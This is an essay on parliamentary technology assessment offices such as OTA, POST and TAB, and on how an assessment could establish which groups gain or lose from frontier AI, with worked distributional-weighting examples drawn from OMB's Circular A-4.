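# Technology Assessment and the Question of Who Benefits from Frontier AI

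## What technology assessment is and what it means to ask who benefits

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's probable effects on society, done to inform public decisions. Most of the people who do it for parliaments work in small public offices. They gather what experts know about a subject such as gene editing or nanotechnology, work out what might follow if the technology spreads, and set out the choices before lawmakers have to vote. Such an office is a parliamentary office whether it sits inside the parliament or works under contract. *Embracing Variety* (Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich, 2014), a comparison of European offices, uses a definition of parliamentary technology assessment in which members of parliament are the "main clients".

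Technology assessment began in the United States because Congress wanted more scientific advice of its own. In the 1960s, the President and the federal agencies could call on a great deal of such advice, while Congress had little. George Miller, who chaired the House committee on science, told a hearing in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith, though they were "not the rubber stamps" of the executive. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) recounts nearly a decade of such complaints before Congress passed *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* that October. The act created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the first parliamentary technology assessment office in the world. Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995 but did not repeal the act.

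Under the act, OTA's basic function was to supply Congress with "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of applications of technology. "Early" means in time for a decision, and "probable" reflects the fact that forecasts can be wrong. "Beneficial and adverse" means that analysts have to look for gains as hard as they look for harm, unlike in a safety inspection. They study applications because the same technical knowledge can have very different effects depending on its use, as nuclear physics does in power plants and weapons.

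Congress then required OTA to identify impacts and, where it could, trace them to their causes. OTA also had to look for other technical methods or programmes that would reach the same goal, compare their impacts, and point out where too little was known to support an estimate. Its reports gave committees information and laid out options, but did not recommend one.

Congress asked for information on "physical, biological, economic, social, and political effects", but none of the duties in the act concerned which groups of people would be affected. An office could have met every duty with a report that a new harvesting machine would raise output and cut farm employment, without mentioning whose output or whose jobs. The terms "economic" and "social" were broad enough to let analysts sort effects by group, but the act left that choice to them.

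Later definitions leave the same gap. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no single authoritative definition. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has made technology assessments since 2002. Its definition, quoted in Sadowski and Guston's *Technology Assessment in the USA*, covers an innovation's "significant primary, indirect, and delayed interactions" with society, the environment and the economy. This is a useful addition to the act because indirect and delayed effects often reach people who never bought the product, and an assessment that ended with the first users would miss them. But the definition still treats society as a single group.

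The European definition is different. *What is Technology Assessment?*, from EPTA, the network of European parliamentary technology assessment bodies, defines the work as "a scientific, interactive and communicative process" that aims to help form public and political opinion, which makes the conversation part of the assessment. Ganzevles and colleagues describe the methods as layers. The first is always analysis, which draws on desk research, interviews and outside experts. An office may then add meetings with interested parties or lay citizens, followed by press work and public debate. When lay people or affected groups help to form the judgment itself, the practice is called participatory assessment.

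### Four ways to attach an office to a parliament

OTA had about 190 staff, and Ganzevles and colleagues put it at ten to fifteen times the size of an average European office. European parliaments adapted the idea to their own habits, so the offices differ most in how close they are to legislators. EPTA's *Organisational rules* distinguish permanent committees, units within the parliamentary administration, and independent institutions with a standing mandate to advise. Counting four types is clearer, because an "independent institution" may be either a contractor or a body with its own public mission.

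In France, legislators carry out technology assessment themselves, through the Parliamentary Office for the Evaluation of Scientific and Technological Choices (OPECST). The office has 18 deputies and 18 senators, allotted in proportion to the strength of the political groups in each chamber. Its chair alternates between the two chambers every three years, and a council of scientists supports the office, according to OPECST (2023). Delvenne, in *Analyse socio-institutionnelle de l'Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST)*, uses the office as an example of the committee model, in which elected members play the main part.

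The United Kingdom has a unit of specialists inside Parliament, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). POST's *What we do* describes it as an impartial research service for members of both houses, and it is best known for short briefings on subjects where the evidence is new or hard to interpret. For its first three years, POST was a charitable foundation outside Parliament, funded by learned societies and scientific foundations. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* records that both houses took over the funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000.

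Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, contracts out its technology assessment. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs the parliament's office of technology assessment, TAB, so the analysts are scientists at a research centre rather than parliamentary staff.

The Rathenau Instituut in the Netherlands is further removed from parliament. It belongs administratively to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences. It advises the Dutch parliament but also has a mission to encourage public debate about science and technology, so a study may serve part of its purpose even if no member of parliament reads it.

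According to the earlier classifications that Ganzevles and colleagues review, offices further from parliament tend to involve a wider circle of participants and use a wider range of methods. Ganzevles and colleagues think distance from parliament is too crude a measure to use alone. Some offices also have governments as clients, and outsiders can take part by sitting on the board, helping to draw up the work programme, providing funding or judging the finished study, so two offices with the same legal form may listen to quite different people.

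All four of these offices were among the six founding members of EPTA in 1990, according to the article *Cross-European Technology Assessment*. EPTA's website gave a total of 23 members in November 2026, but its list in March 2026 had 24 (14 full members and ten associates), so one of the two figures is probably out of date. Full members must operate in Europe, serve a parliament, and have their own budget and secretariat. Associates take part in the work without a vote on the network's council, and they include offices in Chile, Japan, Korea and the United States (GAO). The subjects on the network's lists in late 2026 range from antibiotic resistance to land use and AI agents.

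### Distributional effects and unstated interests

The question of who benefits from a technology is about its distributional effect, which is how its gains and losses fall on different groups, rather than their total.

Suppose a supermarket replaces its staffed tills with self-checkout machines. Each of its 1,000 regular customers saves time worth £20 a year, the owner gains £5,000 after paying for the machines, and ten cashiers each lose £1,500 in wages. Together the customers gain £20,000 and the cashiers lose £15,000, so with the owner's £5,000 the total gain is £10,000, or just under £10 per person affected. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that ten people are £1,500 worse off.

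In general, the total gain from a technology is the sum of every group's gains and losses, so it can be positive even when some groups lose. People who say a technology is good for society are usually talking about this total. Saying it is good for everyone is a much stronger claim, because it requires every group to gain.

How analysts draw the groups also matters. In the example, "customers" includes people with poor eyesight who now queue for the one remaining cashier. If the analyst counts them with the other customers, their loss does not show in the average, just as the cashiers' loss does not show in the total.

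An unstated interest is a stake in the outcome that a participant does not declare, or that nobody at the meeting represents. For example, when a village meets to decide where to put a new bus stop, a shopkeeper might argue for the corner by the church on grounds of road safety, and may be right about the safety, but not mention that the corner is also next to the shop. The people who would use the stop most are night cleaners at the hospital, but the meeting is at eight in the evening, when they are on their way to work, and nobody there speaks for them.

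In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees too often relied for expert advice on the people who had conceived a programme, "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved it. Those scientists may have been honest and well informed, but Congress treated them as experts when they also had a stake in its decision, and it had no advisers of its own to compare them with.

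Declared interests are easier to handle than undeclared ones. Sadowski and Guston contrast offices such as OTA and GAO, which aim at neutrality, with think tanks that have explicit ideological positions. They do not think a position spoils the analysis, provided readers keep in mind how it shapes the choices and framing. Readers can do this only for interests they can see, so undeclared and unrepresented interests deserve their own term.

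### Frontier AI and a promise about everyone

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. "General-purpose" means that one system can draft a contract, write software and explain a blood test without having been built specifically for any of these tasks. Frontier AI has no fixed technical threshold, and a system that counts as frontier one year may not the next.

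The generality of frontier AI makes it harder to work out who benefits than it was for older subjects of technology assessment. An analyst who studies a new pesticide can start with a fairly obvious list: the manufacturer, farmers, farm workers, people who live near the fields, and people who eat the crop. For frontier AI, the list of occupations alone would cover much of the economy, and the same person may both gain and lose. A translator can lose commissions to a system and use the same system to contest an unfair rent increase.

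The people who build and govern the technology have nonetheless made very broad statements about who should gain from it. OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union affirmed that AI should be safe, human-centred and trustworthy "for the good of all". These are statements of aim, which can't be checked against the facts until a company or minister claims that the technology does benefit everyone, or will.

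Such a claim can be read in two ways. The collective reading is that humanity as a whole comes out ahead, which could be true even if hundreds of millions of people were worse off, as long as the total benefit was large enough. The individual reading is that each person comes out ahead. OpenAI's phrase allows either reading, although its charter also has a heading on "broadly distributed benefits", which suggests that OpenAI had more than the total in mind. A person who hears the promise and wonders about their job or pension is surely taking it in the individual sense.

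No one can check the individual reading, that everyone gains, for each of eight billion people, and the total does not test it. An assessment therefore has to look at groups. If a group loses on average, at least some of its members must be losing, and the claim that everyone gains is false. If every group gains on average, some members may still be losing, and only a finer division would find them. Assessing groups can therefore refute a promise about everyone, or make it steadily more believable, but it can't quite prove it.

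Whether an institution could do this credibly for frontier AI depends on how each part of an assessment works. Someone has to set the question and decide whose interests are heard. Analysts then have to work out which groups gain and which lose. Their forecasts may turn out wrong, and the long record on farm biotechnology makes it possible to check such forecasts. Some offices also consult panels of ordinary citizens. The results have to reach lawmakers before they decide, and the office has to survive the annoyance its results cause. AI raises further questions: what assessment offices have already found about winners and losers, how much of the evidence only the companies hold, and which existing or new body could do the work.

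## Who sets the question and whose interests are heard

Analysts in a parliamentary office report who gains and who loses from a technology if somebody asks them to or somebody they consult raises the issue. At OTA, a committee of Congress requested a study, and a panel of outsiders later advised the people writing it. A group with no ally at either stage could be missing from the report without anyone having decided to leave it out.

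### Who could ask for a study

Under the 1972 act, only a committee chair, the Board, or OTA's director in consultation with the Board could start an assessment. A chair could act alone, or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. Anyone else who wanted an assessment, whether another member of Congress, a union, a company or a citizen, had to persuade a chair, the Board or the director.

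In practice, access was even more restricted. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*, an archive published as the office closed, most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member, and many had the backing of several committees. Staff then checked whether OTA had the resources, whether it could usefully answer the question, and whether interest was "broad and bipartisan". The director sent a proposal to the Board, which made the final decision. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress* (2004), a history of the office, describes the minority member's assent as a requirement. The act contains no such rule, so the requirement was probably OTA's own way of keeping partisan requests out.

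OTA's staff could influence its agenda informally, by suggesting topics to committee aides and regularly surveying the committees about what they might want next. Russell Peterson, who ran OTA for less than a year and a half in the late 1970s, tried something more ambitious. He drew up a list of priorities after taking advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. The list included a study of population growth and discussed contraception, which angered Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator on the Board. Peterson resigned in early 1979, by his own account to end the quarrel, although he also left for a job he had long wanted.

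Some critics disliked the topics this system produced. According to the Congressional Research Service, the newspaper reporter Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that many OTA studies concentrated on issues of special concern to Senator Edward Kennedy, who had twice chaired the Board. Lambro also thought the studies were slanted, but his complaint about topics would stand even if every study had been fair, because an office that answers mainly to committee chairs will, over the years, mostly study what worries them.

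Germany lets a wider range of people propose topics. Any Bundestag committee or parliamentary group (in effect, the members of one party) can propose one to TAB. A few members who handle technology assessment then choose topics by consensus, and the committee responsible for research adopts them, according to TAB's *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft* (2025). In the round that ended in June 2026, parliamentary groups and committees submitted about 50 proposals, according to TAB. The research committee approved three full projects and nine shorter studies, to run until the end of 2027, and TAB will write short briefs on six more subjects.

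Consensus stops a majority from filling the programme with its own questions. But it probably also lets any group hold up a question it dislikes, and parties tend to dislike questions whose answers might show their own voters benefiting at someone else's expense. The 2026 list is consistent with that. It includes AI in healthcare, AI in culture and the media, AI agents and new forms of law-making through code, along with subjects far from AI such as deep geothermal energy and microplastics. None of the 12 subjects, as TAB announced them, mentions jobs, wages or incomes. The only one that names an affected group is about how adults' use of digital media affects adolescents. The studies may still cover more than their titles mention, and one on AI in the media would probably have to consider journalists.

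EPTA's members also write one report together each year. The subject was generative AI in 2023, AI and democracy in 2024, the energy mix in 2025 and sustainable urban mobility in 2026. Two of the four are about AI, so the offices evidently expected their parliaments to want help with it. But the choice of subjects is poor evidence of the network's overall priorities, because the office that holds the presidency has a large say in it. The Catalan parliament's advisory board for science and technology held the presidency in 2023 and initiated EPTA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Greek presidency organised the 2026 report. Other members contribute chapters on their own countries, whatever they are working on at home.

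The topics also include little about distribution. The preface to the 2025 report, quoted in EPTA (2025), considers how well societies can "manage the social costs and benefits of the energy transition". For 2026 the organisers asked every member about laws, recent measures, effects on travel habits and quality of life, and citizen and stakeholder involvement, according to EPTA's *Sustainable Urban Mobility* (2026). They did not ask which residents gain or lose from a new bus lane or a car-free centre, although a member could raise this under effects.

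### Whether losers need a committee of their own

If committee chairs control which questions are studied, one hypothesis is that analysts study how gains and losses are distributed when the likely losers have their own committee. Congress divides its committees by subject, and some subjects correspond to particular constituencies. Farmers have an agriculture committee in each house, and OTA also studied their prospects under biotechnology. Workers have the labour committees, but people who struggle with computers have no committee.

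OTA's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) fits the hypothesis. The labour committees of both houses requested it to find out how many office jobs there would be, what skills they would require, and whether working life would get better or worse. About 45 million Americans then worked in offices. OTA gave a chapter to women and minorities as "differentially affected groups". According to an OTA memorandum, the bodies that requested its study of factory automation also included the Senate labour committee and a House subcommittee on labour standards, along with the Joint Economic Committee and the Senate commerce committee.

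The effect of the request is easier to see in OTA's *Technology and Structural Unemployment* (1986), because Congress made its request in stages. In October 1983 the Senate's finance and labour committees asked why adults were losing their jobs through no fault of their own, with special attention to technology. Eight months later the House small business committee asked OTA to add foreign trade, and OTA did. Between 1979 and 1984, 5.1 million people lost a job they had held for at least three years. Machine operators, assemblers and repairers made up 22% of them but only about 7.5% of the workforce. Nearly a third of those who found new work and reported their pay had taken a cut of 20% or more. Women were less likely than men to lose such a job, but had a harder time than white men finding another. OTA also wrote that automation and similar changes "benefit the Nation as a whole", so the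 report covered both the overall benefit and the people who lost out.

The Senate labour committee also asked for a study of displaced homemakers, women who had run a household and then lost their means of support through divorce, widowhood or a spouse's long unemployment. Technology had not caused most of these losses, so an analyst who started with robots would have missed these women. Because the committee asked about them, OTA gave them a chapter and estimated that millions of them had serious employment problems. It also put someone from the Displaced Homemakers Network on the advisory panel.

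OTA's *The Electronic Supervisor* (1987) goes against the hypothesis. It examined how employers used computers to count keystrokes, time transactions and track telephone calls, and how supervisors listened in on conversations with customers. The likely losers were mostly clerical workers, but the House Committee on Government Operations and a judiciary subcommittee on civil and constitutional rights asked for the study, and neither labour committee did. Representative Don Edwards, whom the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) named as the requester, said Congress had to respond to technological threats to people's dignity and privacy.

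A civil liberties subcommittee had asked about surveillance, but OTA's analysts also described how little bargaining power the monitored workers had. They concluded that monitoring usually did not infringe privacy in the strict legal sense, and that the central issues were fairness, dignity, autonomy and control, which they treated as matters of labour relations. They noted that unions represented less than 20% of office workers, and that even union contracts often left the choice of technology to management.

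The hypothesis is therefore false as stated. The losers in 1987 needed only a committee that cared about the kind of harm they faced, not a committee of their own. The evidence still fits a weaker version, that some chair must already regard the harm as committee business. The 1993 study of drug companies' research costs and profits is an example. Neither patients nor taxpayers have a committee to themselves, but committees had worried about drug prices for more than 30 years before the study, and OTA found that federal laboratories had "no mechanism to protect the public's investment" in drug discovery. This evidence is thin, because nearly all of these studies are about work and a list of existing studies can't show which ones nobody requested.

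Even the weaker version is worrying for frontier AI. Translators and call-centre staff could turn to a labour committee, and patients to a health committee, but someone who labels training data in Nairobi has no committee in Washington or Berlin, even though a promise to benefit all of humanity includes them. OTA's 1985 study did include a chapter on office work done offshore, but members of Congress had good reason to read it for its implications for the United States.

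### Panels, reviewers and options

Once the Board had approved a major study, OTA assembled an advisory panel of experts and people from organisations with something to gain or lose. The panel met two or three times during a study, which usually lasted one to two years. Its members suggested other approaches, read documents and criticised the report in its final stages. OTA looked for a wide range of views and did not try to bring the members to agreement. It printed their names and employers at the front of the report, with a note that they did not necessarily endorse it. Contractors, workshops and a round of outside reviewers brought in more people. OTA put the number of panellists and workshop participants at nearly 5,000 a year, while The New Atlantis gives perhaps 2,000 outside experts, which may be a narrower count.

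The panels on working life represented a real mix of interests. The 16 members for the office study included managers from IBM, Digital Equipment, AT&T and the insurer Mutual of Omaha, as well as officials from the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), a government employees' union and Nine-to-Five, an association of working women. The panel for the monitoring study also included the American Civil Liberties Union, and the study's many reviewers and contributors ranged from the United Auto Workers to American Express. No labour committee was behind the request for the monitoring study, but OTA could consult organisations that represented the monitored workers.

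OTA's standing advisory council had a different makeup. When the office closed, six of the ten public members held university posts and four came from business, including a retired president of Dow Chemical and a partner in the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. None was listed as coming from a union or a consumer organisation. It is doubtful that this mattered much. Emilio Daddario, the congressman who first proposed the office and became its first director, told a hearing in 1977 that the council was the product of "a hurried effort" to provide some public input, and that its role was ill-defined.

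In 2006 Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a practical reason for OTA's habit of offering options without a recommendation. Many members of Congress, he said, do not want to be told what to do and prefer a trustworthy account of the pros and cons. One leading congressman complained about this to the *New York Times*, saying Congress needed "clear strategic advice". On distributional questions, though, there is also a reason of principle to leave out a recommendation. An analyst can estimate what self-checkout machines would save shoppers and cost cashiers, but elected officials should decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

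Someone still has to choose the policy options. In the unemployment study, OTA offered Congress ways to respond faster to layoffs, improve training and collect better information about the labour market. It did not specifically address trade, industrial or macroeconomic policy, on the grounds that these have aims and consequences beyond their effect on displacement. That was a reasonable way to keep a large study manageable, but it gave members many options for helping people who lost their jobs and few for reducing job losses.

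The political scientist Bruce Bimber offered an explanation for OTA's restraint in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). He treated neutrality as a survival strategy that suited OTA's position, rather than as a quality that experts either have or lack. An adviser to a president has one boss and gains by being loyal. OTA had to please two parties, two houses and dozens of committees, and it could lose its budget if any large part of Congress became lastingly hostile. An office in that position does best by never being much more useful to one side than to the other.

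OTA's early years, when it looked partisan, support his view. Members of the Board placed their own aides on the staff, and Bimber, quoted in The New Atlantis, thought this damaged OTA's reputation among conservatives and among liberals who were not on the Board. In 1977 a Republican member quit, saying that Kennedy had turned the Board into a "one-man operation". Peterson took over as director on condition that he could hire and fire. By his account, a senator threatened to halve the budget if he went ahead, and he answered that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. OTA's standing rose under the next director, John Gibbons. A single contractor wrote its most disputed paper of the 1980s, on missile defence, without the usual panel.

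If Bimber is right, OTA had to be fair to both Republicans and Democrats because either party could harm it, but it had no comparable reason to treat people no member of Congress had ever heard from as fairly as organised groups.

### The case against neutral experts

Some critics thought the neutrality was partly an illusion. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, argued in *The Rhetoric of Consensus Politics* (1975) that technology assessment presents political choices as technical ones. For example, whether self-checkout raises productivity sounds like an engineering question, but an assessment that starts there gives productivity priority over cashiers' wages, which then look like a side effect.

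Richard Sclove made a more detailed case, aimed at OTA in particular, in *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010). He argued that a panel of experts is not balanced merely because its members disagree. Whichever side they take on a particular issue, specialists tend to want more money for their field and less government interference in it. They are also better educated, richer and better connected than most of the people a technology affects.

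Sclove argues that experts have a motive to play down social and ethical effects, usually without being aware of it. Politicians defer to them on technical matters, but the more a dispute is about fairness or community life, the less reason there is to listen to an engineer over anyone else. He cites disputes over hazardous waste and nuclear power, in which residents talked about unequal power and the disruption of their communities while expert committees talked about the probability of measurable harm.

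Sclove thinks that inviting stakeholders does not fully solve this problem. He imagines an OTA-style study, done decades ago, of the things that made American suburbs less neighbourly, such as air conditioning, private cars and streets without pavements. The consumer representative on the panel worries about cost and safety, the union official about wages, the environmentalist about pollution and the estate agents' representative about zoning. Nobody points out that neighbours may stop talking to each other, though nobody is trying to hide it. Sclove quotes a 2008 National Research Council study to the same effect: widespread interests that no organised group strongly advocates are "likely to have little voice".

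OTA's studies of work support only part of this. They cover the quality of working life, dignity, fairness, and women and minorities at length, so OTA could clearly handle social effects, though Sclove himself calls its treatment of them uneven. The studies of work may have done better because their panels included union officials and a working women's association, who could press the point, whereas no such organisation represents people concerned about a loss of neighbourliness. Still, much of Sclove's case rests on illustration, and the suburban study never took place. He had also pioneered lay panels in the United States and was proposing a national network to run them, which by his own standards is an interest, though he declared it.

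Former OTA staff objected strongly. One of them, in remarks that the Congressional Research Service reproduces, called the charge that citizens took no part "outrageous" and said the process was "nothing if not participatory". Their irritation is understandable, since thousands of outsiders came to OTA every year. But those outsiders were mostly experts and representatives of organised groups, whereas Sclove meant residents who represented no organisation or cause, the sort of people who sit on lay panels.

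Fred Wood, another former staff member, conceded more. He called participation by organised stakeholder groups one of OTA's "bedrock principles", but admitted that it took up time and could "still fall short of attaining fully balanced participation". This is more damaging than anything in Sclove's argument about lay people, because OTA claimed to balance the organised groups but never claimed to have assembled a cross-section of the public.

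### Experts who work for the developers

An OTA-style panel on frontier AI would be harder to fill with experts from outside the industry. In 1985 the companies that sold office computers knew a great deal about them, but so did the professors from New York University and Miami University who sat on the panel. In AI, expertise has moved towards the companies. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. An office that chose its panel on knowledge alone would therefore end up with many current and former employees of the firms whose products it was assessing, though the figures don't show that money sways anyone's judgment.

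Printing each member's employer, as OTA did, would reveal only some conflicts of interest. A professor would be listed under a university even if an AI developer funds the professor's laboratory, supplies its computing or expects to hire its students. Someone who left a developer to work for a charity may still own the developer's shares.

An example from medicine shows how far this can go. Sclove cites a 2009 *New York Times* article about the drug company Wyeth, which spent tens of millions of dollars over several decades on influential doctors, medical societies, scientific publications and courses. The company encouraged doctors to prescribe hormone drugs to menopausal women while playing down the health risks. A parliamentary office seeking leading experts on menopause in those years might have had trouble assembling a panel with no financial ties to Wyeth.

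Sclove's argument about what experts leave out probably applies more strongly to frontier AI. The people who build AI systems are the acknowledged authorities on what the systems can do, and they keep that authority as long as the discussion of benefits stays on capability. If a law firm uses AI to draft contracts in a tenth of the time, an engineer can vouch for the speed. But the engineer has no special authority on whether the saving goes to the partners or the clients, or on what happens to the junior lawyers who used to do the drafting.

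An assessment office shouldn't exclude developers' staff, because it can't assess these systems without them. It could hear them as witnesses and reserve the panel for people who declare their grants, shares and consulting fees as well as their employers. The same rule should apply to people funded by foundations and campaign groups with strong views about AI. Some panel members should be chosen because they know a trade that AI is changing. Translators' associations and nurses' unions could each send someone. It is harder to see whom to invite on behalf of a 15-year-old who would have become a translator and now won't, because that person belongs to no association and will never be among the translators laid off.

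## How an assessment assigns gains and losses to groups

A well-chosen panel can tell an analyst which groups to look at, but not whether they gain or lose, or by how much. To estimate that, the analyst has to divide the population into groups, fix a baseline without the technology, estimate who will adopt it and when, trace the effects to each group, and repeat the work under different policies.

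Some of the most detailed official advice on these steps concerns regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal rules for the US president, advised agencies in *Circular A-4* (2023) on how to estimate a rule's effects on different groups. OMB has since withdrawn the circular, but most of its advice applies equally to technologies.

In a hypothetical case, an insurance company with 1,000 staff brings in an AI system that reads claims. The staff include 200 specialists who earn $120,000 a year, 700 claims adjusters who earn $60,000 and 100 clerks who earn $40,000. A real assessment would also cover customers, shareholders and competing insurers.

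### Five steps and where they go wrong

Analysts should draw groups where they expect the effects to differ. At the insurer that means grouping by occupation, but for another technology it could mean grouping by region, age, disability or size of firm. The most likely mistake is to make the groups too broad, as with the supermarket's customers. OMB gives the example of a rule that affects only the poorest tenth of people. If the analyst divides the population into quarters, the average effect on the poorest quarter will understate the effect on that tenth.

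The baseline is what would have happened to each group without the technology, and the usual mistake is to use the present instead. Suppose the insurer had 100 clerks and was already losing 3% of them a year because customers had started filing claims online. After five years it would have had about 86 clerks anyway. If it has 60, the AI system accounts for about 26 lost jobs, not 40. OMB advised agencies to set a separate baseline for each group where trends differ. It also warned that a policy can look unfair when viewed in isolation even though it corrects an existing unfairness. Free AI tutoring for rural schools might be such a policy if city pupils already have tutors.

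The right baseline for assessing frontier AI depends on the question. An analyst asking whether the technology benefits everyone has to compare the world with it to a world without it. A parliament choosing a policy has to compare its options with doing nothing, in which case companies elsewhere will go on building and selling the systems.

Analysts next need to estimate who will adopt the technology and when, since not everyone who could use it will, and adopters won't all start at the same time. OMB pointed out that fewer people claim a public benefit than are entitled to it, because of paperwork, cost or lack of information, and that the rate may differ between groups. The first insurer to use the system can keep the savings as profit, but once its competitors have it they will probably cut premiums, and the gain will pass to customers. Analysts could therefore identify different winners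 over one year than over ten. OTA's 1986 forecast for farm biotechnology depended on which farms would adopt first. For AI, the companies hold much of the data on who uses their systems.

The analyst then traces the effects on income, work, health and power to each group. Many analyses stop too early, at whoever feels the effect first. In OMB's example, a rule raises costs for a manufacturer, which may pass some of the increase on to customers, while its owners and workers share the rest. Savings spread in the same way. Taxes also divide gains between a group and the government. If a group's wages rise by $100 and it pays 20% in tax, OMB would credit the group with $80 and the government with $20.

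If one insurer wins $1 million of business from another, the gain and loss roughly cancel, and OMB would normally call it a transfer. An assessment of only the total can leave it out, but a distributional assessment has to report both sides because the gain and loss affect different people, including each insurer's staff.

Some effects have no obvious price, and OMB advised agencies to report those in other units, such as the number of accidents in each group. Changes in power are harder to count. For example, the insurer's adjusters may get a bonus while the new system records how long they spend on each claim, which gives managers an advantage in the next pay talks.

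In the last step, the analyst repeats the estimates under different policies. The insurer's clerks, for instance, would fare very differently if it installed the system at once than if it phased in the same system over ten years as clerks retired. Analysing only the policy the client already favours is a mistake, because readers will then take the result for a property of the technology. OMB told agencies that analyse distribution to do so for every alternative they consider.

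### Four questions to ask in the open

An analyst could take all five steps and still leave the results in an appendix. In *Technologies of Humility* (2003), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, argued that questions about distribution belong in public debate from the start. She was writing about methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which she called "technologies of hubris". Analysts who use them concentrate on what they can measure, so a precise result can look like a complete one. People who can't put an objection into the experts' terms have trouble getting a hearing. The experts also seldom revisit their starting assumptions. For example, toxicologists kept refining their tests while assuming that people are exposed to one chemical at a time.

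Jasanoff proposed supplementing these methods with questions under four headings: framing (what is the purpose?), vulnerability (who will be hurt?), distribution (who benefits?) and learning (how can we know?).

At the insurer, the answer to the framing question affects all the others, much as Wynne argued about productivity. If the purpose is to pay every valid claim, not just settle claims faster, customers whose claims the system wrongly refuses become central. Vulnerability depends on more than income. Two clerks on the same pay will not suffer equally if one of them lives in a town with no other large employer. Jasanoff complained that analysts sort people by physical and biological risk and overlook history, place and social ties. Learning is difficult because people explain the same events differently. After the layoffs, managers may blame competition while the clerks blame the software,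 because they disagree about the baseline.

Most of her examples of official attempts to deal with distribution are failures. European policymakers dropped a proposed test of biotechnology's social and economic impact after a brief debate. President Clinton's 1994 order on environmental justice had few dramatic results. She also mentions the closure of OTA, which "arguably had the duty" to evaluate such impacts. She needs the "arguably" because the 1972 act that created OTA did not mention distribution.

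In 1998 an American cotton seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seed, which would have forced farmers to buy new seed every season. When rumours spread that Monsanto would buy the company, a campaign group called the Rural Advancement Foundation International organised worldwide opposition, and Monsanto backed down. Jasanoff describes this as popular technology assessment. The campaigners stopped the product but did not estimate which farmers would have gained or lost from it. Jasanoff said her own four headings had "untested force".

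### Adding up the groups

Even if the analyst publishes a full table of groups, a politician will probably want to know whether the technology does more good than harm overall. The usual answer is to add up the dollars. An alternative is a weighted sum, in which a dollar counts for more when it goes to a poorer group:

W = Σ n_g · w_g · d_g, with w_g = (y_ref / y_g)^ε

For each group g, n_g is the number of people, d_g is the gain or loss per person, and y_g is the income per person. The weight w_g depends on how that income compares with a reference income, y_ref, which is often the median. The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how much more a dollar counts for poorer people. If ε is 0, every weight is 1 and W is the unweighted total of gains and losses. If ε is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone with half the income.

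Suppose the analyst finds that each specialist at the insurer gains $9,000 a year, each adjuster gains $500 and each clerk loses $12,000. The sums below use a reference income of $60,000 and an ε of 1.

| Group | People | Income | Change per person | Plain total | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 200 | $120,000 | +$9,000 | +$1,800,000 | 0.5 | +$900,000 |
| Adjusters | 700 | $60,000 | +$500 | +$350,000 | 1 | +$350,000 |
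| Clerks | 100 | $40,000 | −$12,000 | −$1,200,000 | 1.5 | −$1,800,000 |
| All staff | 1,000 | | | **+$950,000** | | **−$550,000** |

The same estimates give a plain total of a $0.95 million gain and a weighted total of a $0.55 million loss. The weighted total changes from a gain to a loss when ε rises past about 0.6. At that value, a dollar to a clerk counts nearly twice as much as a dollar to a specialist, so anyone who would give clerks a higher relative weight than that will judge the system harmful overall. OMB calls such a value a "switch point". The choice of reference income does not affect the sign, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor.

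The estimated gains and losses matter as much as ε. If the clerks found new jobs quickly and lost only $8,000 each, the weighted total would be slightly positive even with ε at 1. Two people who disagree about the system may therefore be disagreeing about the labour market rather than fairness.

The way the analyst groups people can also change the sign of W. Suppose the analyst splits the 1,000 staff into equal quarters by income and gives each quarter a weight based on its median income, as in OMB's formula. The poorest quarter consists of the 100 clerks and 150 adjusters, so its median income is $60,000 and its weight is 1. The clerks' losses then get no extra weight, and W is about +$0.04 million instead of −$0.55 million. OMB warned that weighted results are less informative when the groups are coarse.

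The last of the five steps is to try other policies. If the company took $6,000 a year from each specialist's gain and paid it to the clerks, the specialists would still gain $3,000 each, the adjusters would gain $500, and the clerks would lose nothing. The weighted total would then be positive for any value of ε. The plain total would still be $0.95 million, so by that measure neither arrangement is better.

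### Weights in American regulation

The 2023 version of Circular A-4 gave US agencies an official formula of this kind. OMB used the national median as the reference income and set ε at 1.4, which it called a reasonable estimate. At that value, the insurer's weighted total would be about −$1.08 million. A household with a third of the median income would get a weight of about 4.7, and one with ten times the median would get a weight of about 0.04.

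The weights were optional. Agencies that used them also had to publish the traditional total, and could not treat the weighted figure as their main estimate if it was less informative. The new circular applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from 1 January 2025 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2025). On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and OMB did so in February.

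The weights were available for less than a year, which is too short to show whether they would have changed many decisions. Trump revoked the whole circular, so the withdrawal was not a judgment on the weights in particular. His order told agencies to identify ten rules for repeal for every new one and to bring the total added cost of new rules well below zero. That cap limits the cost of rules regardless of who benefits from them.

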